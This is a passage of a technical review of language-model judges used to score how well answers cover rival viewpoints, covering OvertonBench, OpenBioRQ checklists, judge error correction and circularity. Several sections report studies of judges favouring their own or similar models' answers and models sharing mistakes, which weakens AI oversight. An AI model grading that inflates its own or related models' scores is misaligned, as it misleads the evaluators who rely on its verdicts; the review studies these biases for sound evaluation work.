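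Judges often do fairly well on both percentage agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83 per cent across 13 studies, and kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 across ten. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge that checked whether proposed laws were valid agreed with the combined labels of five experts 92 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Pairs of those experts had kappas between 0.82 and 0.91, so the judge agreed with the combined labels about as well as the two experts who differed most agreed with each other.

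A good average can hide a weakness on unusual answers. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested judges on riddles from many cultures and found kappas of around 0.80 with human raters. But the judges rejected 25 to 29 per cent of the valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5 per cent of the answers that people had labelled simply as correct. In a research dispute, the unusual answer is often the minority theory. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking judges against people particularly on perspectives that are less familiar to the judge. If a sample contains 200 true matches and only ten involve plasmons, a judge can miss all ten and still find 95 per cent of the matches.

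### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Poole-Dayan and colleagues base their measure of coverage on people's own judgments. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of the benchmark's 60 questions are about politics, such as whether to tighten gun control, and the other 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether working hard is the best way to succeed.

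Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote a short opinion and rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. The study produced 28,992 ratings.

The votes replace a written reference list. A program grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. Members approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from outside it, so the groups reflect real differences but overlap. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's mean rating of the answer is at least 4, and the answer's score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

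A poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrates this with a question about carbon emissions. One group of 49 people wanted strict rules, a group of three wanted rules that took account of the economy, and a group of eight opposed regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the group of 49, so its coverage was 1/3 = 0.33. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the group of three and also scored 0.33. Weighting the groups by size changes the scores to 49/60 = 0.82 for o4-mini and 3/60 = 0.05 for Maverick.

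Across all 60 questions, the models' average scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one group per question would have scored 0.17. If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight models covers it, the score is 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints had no answer that satisfied their supporters. On the political questions, o4-mini ranked first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the others DeepSeek V3 ranked first and o4-mini second to last.

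About 60 people answered each question, and the program sorted them into seven to ten groups on average, so many groups were very small and one person's rating could decide whether the answer covered a viewpoint. The ratings also measure whether people feel represented, not whether an answer states their view correctly. A physicist who favours superexchange might give a low rating to an answer that explains her theory accurately but then prefers spin fluctuations. For a research question, it would be better to ask her whether the explanation is accurate.

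### A judge that predicts people's ratings

Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language-model judge could replace the participants. For the 15 political questions, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each person had rated each answer. They gave it the person's written opinion and the person's ratings of the other seven models' answers to the same question.

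The judge's predictions of a person's ratings were off by an average of 0.66 points on a five-point scale. The researchers compared this with a simple rule that averages the person's seven other ratings and rounds to a whole number, without using the opinion or the answers. The rule's average error was 0.70 points, only 0.04 more than the judge's.

An earlier pilot suggests that most of the judge's accuracy came from seeing the person's other ratings. On 250 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average error of 0.59 when it saw only the person's other ratings, 0.64 when it also saw their written opinion, and 1.05 when it saw only the written opinion. An evaluator scoring an answer about the cuprates seldom has physicists' ratings of seven other answers, so 1.05 is probably the better estimate of a judge's error there. With the threshold for coverage at 4, an error of a whole point can easily change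 whether a viewpoint counts as covered.

The error of 0.66 also applies only to the original instruction, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge given the reworded instruction in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* agrees with people.

### Where the correlation of 0.88 comes from

The main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 between its scores and the human ones. For *n* items without ties, where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, the formula for rank correlation is

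$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Poole-Dayan and colleagues obtained the 0.88 by replacing one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions and keeping the human ratings of the other seven. They correlated the resulting scores with the all-human scores, repeated this for each model, and averaged the correlations. Because the other seven models had human ratings in both sets of scores, most of the order was fixed regardless of the judge's predictions. A judge that ranked the replaced model at random would still get an average correlation of 0.84.

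The paper also gives the judge's score for each of the eight models, so the two complete rankings can be compared directly.

| Model | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
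| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 62, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 62)/(8 × 63) = 1 − 372/504 = 0.26. This is consistent with the published figure, because putting the judge's scores into the human ranking one at a time gives an average correlation of 0.88 to 0.90, depending on how one breaks a tie. For an evaluator who plans to replace people altogether, 0.26 is the relevant figure.

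Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the disagreement, since the judge ranked it first and people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68, but an evaluator without human ratings cannot know which model to leave out.

The correlation of 0.26 is imprecise because it is based on only eight models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these data cannot show whether the judge ranks models well or badly. The human scores are also close together, between 0.219 and 0.358, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed reliably from the average. A new sample of participants could easily reorder the six models between them. The judge's scores differ from people's by 0.046 on average, which is a third of the range of human scores.

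The researchers suggest using the judge to shortlist models before a human study. Its top four models include three of the four that people ranked highest, whereas a random four would include two on average. That is a modest advantage, but a developer with dozens of candidates might still find it useful.

They also used the judge to score three newer models that no participant had rated. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, which put Grok-4 second and Gemini 3 Pro last among the eleven models. These rankings are very uncertain because the judge overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10.

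### OpenBioRQ and its frozen checklists

OvertonBench requires people who hold each view, but *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) scores answers to unsolved research questions without them. The benchmark has 12,553 biomedical questions. A language model extracted about half of them from papers and trial registries, and the rest come from research priorities set by expert bodies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The model also rewrote each question to make sense on its own.

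Jeong first checked whether the questions were open by relying on how the source had described them, and this method labelled none of them as answered. Jeong then wrote a program that looks up later papers that cite the source, or the current status of a clinical trial. A model decides from this evidence alone whether the question is still open, and it must cite the items it used. If it cites something that is not in the evidence, the question's status becomes "unknown". On a sample of 200 questions, the new method changed 56.5 per cent of the labels.

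The check found no resolved questions among the 657 hardest. Some may still have been resolved, because the check can miss an answer that appears in a clinical guideline or emerges gradually from several papers. Jeong did not measure how often that happens.

A language model also writes a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question, and the checklist is then frozen, so every answer faces the same criteria. There are four types:

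- **Must mention:** a fact, mechanism or method that belongs in the answer.
- **Must acknowledge:** a gap or uncertainty that the answer has to admit.
- **Must ground:** a claim that needs real evidence, such as a paper or trial result.
- **Must avoid:** something the answer should not do, such as present an open question as settled or invent a citation.

Each criterion *i* has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. A judge gives it a value *v* of 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if the answer partly meets it and 0 if not. For a "must avoid" criterion, 1 means that the answer avoided the fault. The score is

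$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and an answer passes at 0.5. On 423 questions that three openly available models had all failed, GPT-5.5 passed 59.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro passed 28.8 per cent.

One question is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its seven criteria have a total weight of 18. An answer could say only that no such treatment has reached clinical trials for Alzheimer's, and that improving clearance might not be enough to alter the disease. It would meet both "must acknowledge" criteria (weight 6) and both "must avoid" criteria (weight 5), and would pass with a score of 11/18 = 0.61 without naming a mechanism or citing a source. Models seldom earned credit this way. GLM-5.1 obtained only 5.5 per cent of the available "must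 acknowledge" credit on the 657 hardest questions. But the example shows that an answer can pass without covering the rival positions. To measure coverage with such a checklist, an evaluator would write one "must mention" criterion for each rival position and report the share met separately from the other criteria.

### Agreement between judges

Two judges agreed far more when they scored answers against a frozen checklist than when they scored them on a few general qualities. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. A criterion such as "names sleep-enhancing drugs as a way to increase clearance" leaves much less room for interpretation than a general quality, for which each judge has to set its own standard.

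Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a checklist for the cuprates omits plasmons, no judge that follows it will penalise an answer for leaving them out. If it requires only that the answer "discusses magnetism", every judge will accept a background remark as a theory of pairing. A specialist would object to both faults, but agreement between the judges would stay high. Jeong leaves the comparison with experts to later work, so the 0.82 agreement between judges does not show that the scores are right.

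Jeong compared two judges, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a person on a related task, deciding whether a cited paper supports the claim attached to it. The judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755. An author who is not a medical expert checked 50 citations without seeing the judges' decisions and found that six did not support their claims. GLM-5.1 had flagged 18 as unsupportive, and Opus had flagged 11.

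Both judges caught five of the six citations the person rejected. GLM-5.1 agreed with the person on 36 of the 50 citations (72 per cent) and Opus on 43 (86 per cent). The kappas are only 0.29 and 0.51, because the person accepted most of the citations and chance alone would therefore produce a lot of agreement. Jeong had deliberately included many citations on which the judges disagreed with each other, which would lower the figures. The judges may also have been right where they differed from the person, since a non-expert can mistake a paper on the right topic for one that supports the claim, but only specialists could settle that.

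Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. For ten judges built on small models, *r* was 0.206, so *n*_eff is 10/2.85 = 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three of them count as about 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Choosing the better answer is not the same as matching positions, but *Decision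 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges applied written grading criteria. They agreed more with one another than with human labels.

Measured agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters accepted 54, 52 and 70 per cent of the same 50 answers, so a judge that accepted 70 per cent would look lenient beside two of them and accurate beside the third. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with 16 experts. Pairs of experts had an average rank correlation of only 0.158, while the judge had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the judge's advantage, because individual quirks cancel out in an average, which makes it easier to match than a single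 expert. A fairer comparison for the judge's 0.715 is one expert's correlation with the average of the other fifteen, which would be about 0.34 if every pair of experts correlated at 0.158.

The judge still does better. In a research dispute, however, averaging the ratings may remove disagreement that the evaluator wants to preserve. If supporters of two rival theories disagree about whether an answer presents each theory properly, their average rating matches neither side's. An evaluator should compare the judge separately with specialists from each school.

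### How judge error distorts coverage

To predict the effect of a judge's mistakes on a coverage score, an evaluator needs two error rates, which a single agreement figure combines. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how the two affect a score. Applied to coverage, their formula is

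$$\text{apparent} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true})$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. On a sample with equal numbers of matches and non-matches, it would agree with people 82.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than PluralEval's judge did.

| True coverage | Credit for true matches | Credit for non-matches | Apparent coverage |
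|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210 | 0.495 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 0.625 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |

This judge inflates the scores of the narrowest answers most, because they leave out more positions that it can mistakenly count as present. An answer that presents 30% of the positions scores about 0.5, and one that presents none scores 0.30. The judge's score is too low only when true coverage exceeds 0.86.

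### Whether a lenient judge leaves comparisons intact

Many evaluators care more about which model does better than about the scores themselves, and PluralEval argues that these comparisons remain valid despite its judge's leniency.

If the error rates are equal for all models, their ranking stays correct, but the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.65. True values of 0.30 and 0.50, for example, would be measured as 0.495 and 0.625, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.13. An evaluator would need about two and a half times as many decisions to detect the smaller gap equally reliably, so a real difference between two models might look like chance.

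But one judge following one instruction can have different error rates for different models, because the rates also depend on what the answers contain. This difference reversed the ranking of the two invented answers about the cuprates. The first answer did not present seven of the listed mechanisms as causes, but the lenient rule accepted four of them, so the specificity was 3/7 = 0.43, compared with 1.00 for the second answer.

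Smaller differences in the judge's specificity between models can also mislead. Suppose the model with a true coverage of 0.50 still has an apparent coverage of 0.625. If the judge's specificity is 0.51 instead of 0.70 for the model with a true coverage of 0.30, that model's apparent coverage is also about 0.625. If the specificity is any lower, its apparent coverage is higher than the other model's.

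Reversals like this happen in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges read two models' reasoning on biology questions and decide whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6 per cent of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8 per cent, so Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. The judge Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's, and it scored Gemma 12.7 points behind. A second judge scored Gemma 11.5 points behind.

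The judge also reversed the order of two models in OvertonBench. GPT-4.1 was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.042 in the human ratings, but the judge underrated GPT-4.1 and overrated Claude, which put Claude ahead by 0.132. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the size of the judge's error differed between models by more than chance would explain. They describe the differences as marginal, which is true of individual ratings, but errors in the same direction do not cancel when the evaluator averages many ratings of one model.

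### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the distortion:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{apparent} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Correcting the apparent coverage of 0.495 gives (0.495 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.30. People have to label a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate its error rates, and that sample limits how precise the correction can be. If specialists label 100 matches and 100 non-matches, the corrected 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.40, however many other answers the judge grades.

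People need to label a sample of answers from each model. When Fiedler used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to correct both models' scores, Mistral Large's false 12.7-point gap grew to 33 points. A better method starts from the share of correct answers in each model's labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between that sample and the remaining answers. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should make a weaker claim.

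All such corrections assume that the human labels are right, which is a strong assumption for matching positions because the two people in Chen and Choi's test agreed only moderately. Specialists who can label only a few hundred decisions should first resolve their disagreements. They should also draw the decisions from every model in the comparison, with extra examples of the rarer positions, so that the evaluator can report sensitivity and specificity for each model.

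## When does grading one model with another become circular?

A score becomes circular when the grader makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, not merely because the grader is a model. A reference list written by a model also tends to omit the same positions that models' answers omit, and correcting the judge's errors does not add the missing positions.

### Five points where a model can enter

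A model can do any of five jobs in scoring coverage, and each can introduce a different error.

| Job | Error it can introduce | Would a human check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | The questions suit the model that wrote them | Rarely, because each question looks reasonable by itself |
| Writing the list | The list omits positions that the answers also omit | Only if specialists say what is missing |
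| Extracting positions from an answer | An unfamiliar position disappears or merges with a familiar one | Yes, if a specialist reads the answer first |
| Matching | Near misses count as matches, more often in some models' answers than in others' | Yes, if a specialist rechecks the verdicts |
| Giving the final grade | Answers resembling the judge's own get higher grades | Only if the person already knows the rival positions |

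The same model often has more than one role in an evaluation. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, the model Sabiá-4 writes the grading criteria, applies them and is one of the 21 models under test. The paper acknowledges the potential circularity and offers two safeguards: the criteria come from the exams' official answers, and people agreed substantially with the judge's verdicts (a kappa of about 0.69), with no sign that it favoured any family of models. Unresolved research questions have no official answers, so only the human check would be available for them.

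*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors add up when a model both writes a test and grades it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three then translated every text into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher (out of three) on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The effect may be smaller for research questions in English, because the models' texts were most repetitive and distinctive in languages with little training data.

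*Silencer* (2025) divides the advantage a model has on a test it wrote into the parts that come from the questions' subjects, their wording and the stored correct answers. The stored answers contributed most. In a coverage score, the reference list serves the same purpose as the stored answers, so it is probably the most important part to check.

### What missing positions do to a score

Suppose a field has ten positions. A model lists six of them, and an answer presents five of those six and nothing else. The answer's measured coverage is 5/6 = 0.83, but its true coverage is 5/10 = 0.50. Its validity is 1.00, so that score doesn't reveal the omissions either.

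An incomplete list does not always inflate the score. Let *q* be the share of the field's positions that are on the list, *m* the answer's coverage of the listed positions and *u* its coverage of the unlisted ones. Then

$$\text{measured coverage} - \text{true coverage} = (1-q)(m-u)$$

In this example, the difference is 0.4 × (0.83 − 0) = 0.33. If the six entries had been chosen at random, the answer would on average present half of the listed positions and half of the unlisted ones, so the difference would average zero. The score is inflated only because the list and the answer omit the same positions.

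The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model with different training presents three of the listed positions and all four unlisted ones, which the other model's answer omits. Its true coverage is 7/10 = 0.70, but its measured coverage is only 3/6 = 0.50. Its measured validity is 3/7 = 0.43, because the four unlisted positions are scored as if the model had made them up.

Adding more judges cannot fix this. Nine perfect judges who check the first answer against the six entries will all find five matches, for an average score of 0.83. Human judges would not help either if they used the same list. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) has a similar problem. Its developers used 21 criteria to improve an AI system, and human raters then used the same 21 to compare it with human audiologists. The raters did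 not know which responses came from the AI, but the paper acknowledges that blinding alone does not remove the circularity.

Other experiments show how much judgements depend on the criteria used. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92.0 per cent of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61.0 per cent with criteria written by Gemini, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. On the same benchmark, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was right 60.3 per cent of the time with its own criteria. An openly available model scored 59.0 per cent with its own criteria and 83.1 per cent with human ones, so the quality of the criteria mattered far more than the choice between these two models.

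The faults that researchers have found in these criteria would also matter for lists of positions, although a model might be better at listing the positions in a scientific debate than at describing what makes an answer good. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models capture some of the general intent of expert-written criteria but miss the fine detail. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that the criteria one model writes are consistent with each other but differ markedly from those of other models. If a model produces the same list ten times, the repetition may therefore reflect the model's own tendencies, and the list may still be incomplete.

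*Support Vector Rubrics* also improves automatic criteria by selecting the ones that best separate pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart, which brought accuracy to within 0.3 points of the human criteria. Using this method on a list of positions would be risky. If no assistant mentions plasmons, an entry for plasmons cannot separate any two answers, so the method could drop it.

### From self-preference to shared mistakes

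Researchers first noticed the problem as self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between summaries. If two judges shared the same unbiased standard, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's should add up to 100 per cent (70 and 30, for example). The rates added up to more than 100 per cent for each pair of models.

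GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own summaries, the better a model became at recognising them, the more it preferred them. These results concern preference between answers, so a judge that prefers its own style might still report correctly whether an answer mentions plasmons.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often favoured their own answers because those answers were better. Unjustified self-preference appeared mainly on tasks the judge had itself got wrong, and having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced it. When a research question is unresolved, nobody can check which answer is correct to tell whether a judge's preference for its own answer is justified.

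Excluding the judge from the models being graded is not enough, because judges also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges, which marked free-text answers to exam-style questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The paper measured how alike two models were by how often they made the same mistakes on a multiple-choice version, after allowing for chance. Models that were more like the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, because better models also resembled the judges more. When the paper controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65.

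One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41 per cent. These judges had to rely on what they had learned in training, as a judge does when it grades an answer for balance without a reference list, so the result is more relevant to overall grades than to matching answers against such a list.

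*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared mistakes on a larger scale. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

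Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A reference list written by a model could likewise give too much credit to answers that share its gaps and too little to answers that fill them. This evidence is indirect, because choosing the same wrong option differs from leaving out the same position, but it is a reason to doubt that lists from several companies' models will fill each other's gaps.

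### Favouritism in yes-or-no verdicts

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the closest evidence on matching. Its judges decided whether an answer met a written criterion, which is similar to deciding whether an answer presents a listed position. The researchers measured how often a judge marked an unmet criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

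Twelve models served as both judges and contestants. On simple instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. The ratios for computer code varied far more. GPT-5's was 20, but its verdicts on code were 97 per cent accurate overall, so that ratio compares errors that were probably rare.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.54, and it gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100 compared with its treatment of other models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave itself nearly 11. But Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, so it was stricter with its own answers. The researchers compared each model's grades with a majority vote of five models, which may hide favouritism they share.

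Favouritism raises a judge's own coverage score more when the judge is lenient. Suppose every answer has a true coverage of 0.50, and a judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the positions missing from unrelated models' answers and 15 per cent of those missing from its own. The ratio is 1.5, but favouritism adds only 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 to the judge's own score. With rates of 30 and 45 per cent, the ratio is the same but the increase is 0.075. Making the judge stricter therefore also limits the effect of favouritism.

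Pombal and colleagues found much more favouritism when judges compared two answers directly, which supports using a list. They also found slightly more favouritism when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria together. An evaluator may have to accept that small increase, because checking positions one at a time prevents repetition from inflating coverage.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no favouritism. Six configurations of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded one another using the official marking guidance. Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864.

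This seems to conflict with the results of Pombal and colleagues, but the judges had different tasks. To decide whether code would pass a test, a judge has to work out what the code does, and it may repeat the mistake that produced the faulty code. Most of Lin's questions came with an official answer, so the judge only had to compare two texts. Matching answers to a list of positions is closer to Lin's task if each entry explains its position fully. If an entry just says "nematicity", the judge has to rely on what it learned about the theory in training, so gaps in its knowledge again affect the verdict.

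### Why a panel of judges adds so little

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judge models from different families reduced favouritism but did not remove it. The judges may also make the same errors in matching, which a majority vote would preserve.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on entailment, the relation that many matching rules rely on. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Under the formula Hossain and colleagues used for effective judges, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

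All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. On a second set of 1,000 pairs, the panel was right 77.7 per cent of the time and the best judge 84.2 per cent. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs in the first set, and were still wrong on about 9 per cent of them.

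Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so these error rates are higher than an evaluator would see on clear cases. But research positions also involve many unclear cases. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, any number of similar judges is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights.

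Asking one model many times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated judgments by Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, nine judgments are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.95) = 1.05 independent ones. That study, which tested preferences between answers, also found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges had the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that panels of different models did not help with applying written criteria either.

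### AstaBench: a list made from the answers it grades

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests for AI research assistants. One of them, ScholarQA-CS2, contains 100 computer-science questions that people had asked a literature-search tool. For its coverage score, a model is involved in making the list, matching and grading. The researchers measured part of the circularity this creates.

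An earlier version relied on lists written by two annotators, which reflected their personal preferences. To get a wider range, Bragg and colleagues collected answers from ten systems: eight research assistants and two language models that answered without searching the literature. For each question, a judge extracts the important points from all ten answers and labels each point "answer critical" or "valuable". It then groups similar points, and the groups form the list. The same judge later scores an answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it covers each group, and critical groups count twice as much as valuable ones.

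Suppose a list has four critical groups and four valuable ones. An answer that fully covers three critical groups and partly covers two valuable ones scores (3 × 2 + 2 × 0.5)/(4 × 2 + 4) = 7/12 = 0.58. This coverage score makes up a quarter of the final grade. The rest depends on whether the citations support the claims, whether the claims have adequate citations and whether each paragraph is relevant.

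The official judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its scores correlated at 0.995 with those of the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was an adequate substitute. But because the two are closely related, this does not show that a judge from another company would agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the ten systems that supplied points for the lists.

A system whose answers helped make the lists has an advantage. To measure this advantage, the researchers left out five systems with competitive coverage scores, one at a time. Each time, they rebuilt the lists from the other nine systems' answers and scored the omitted system again.

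| System left out | Change in its coverage score |
|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA (with tables), Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review | Down by an average of 2.5 points out of 100 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Down by less than 1 point, which could be chance |

In separate tests with lists from only four systems, leaving a system out lowered its score by an average of 5 points. Larger pools therefore reduce the advantage of contributing to the lists. A new assistant that did not contribute may still score a few points lower than an equally good one that did, which is enough to change a close ranking.

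The test can detect this advantage but not whether the list is complete, and its result looks better the more alike the assistants are. Suppose ten assistants answer the cuprate question and all present the same seven of the nine mechanisms, omitting plasmons and bipolarons. Leaving out any one assistant changes neither the list nor the scores, so the test shows no bias. Yet each assistant has a measured coverage of 7/7 = 1.00 and a true coverage of 7/9 = 0.78.

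An assistant's score can also drop because it alone gave a valid answer. If only one assistant mentions plasmons, leaving that assistant out removes the entry from the list, and the assistant's score may fall. A physicist would say that plasmons belong on the list, so the assistant deserved the credit. An evaluator should check which entries disappeared before treating a drop as bias.

Bragg and colleagues also compared the final grades with the views of expert annotators, who ranked answers from six systems, three at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau was 0.467, which corresponds to 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order and 4 in opposite orders. A random ranking would agree at least that well about 14 per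 cent of the time.

When the researchers excluded Elicit, whose answers the experts consistently disliked, tau rose to 0.800, meaning that the judge and the experts ranked nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. The judge may well be reliable for those five systems. But the researchers excluded Elicit after seeing the experts' preferences, and someone grading a new system would not know whether experts would dislike it in the same way. The experts also judged overall quality, including organisation and flow, so neither tau value measures how well the coverage scores agree with human judgments of coverage.

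### What each remedy can miss

Choosing a judge from another model family is easy and reduces direct self-preference. But Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves, which this doesn't prevent, and a judge from any family will overlook a position that the list omits. Changing the judge is still a useful test, because if the ranking changes a lot, the result depends on the judge. If the ranking stays the same, the judges may be right or may share an error.

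Human-written lists address the largest risk, provided that people don't start from a model's draft. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared ways of scoring 45 sets of answers to search questions. GPT-4o listed the facts a good answer should contain and matched them to the answers. The resulting ranking of the 45 sets had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the ranking people produced using model-drafted lists they had edited, but 0.727 with the ranking people produced using lists written from scratch. Part of the difference arose because fewer questions had lists written from scratch, but tau was still 0.826 on an equally small set of questions with edited lists. The researchers suggest that the draft may have anchored the editors' choices.

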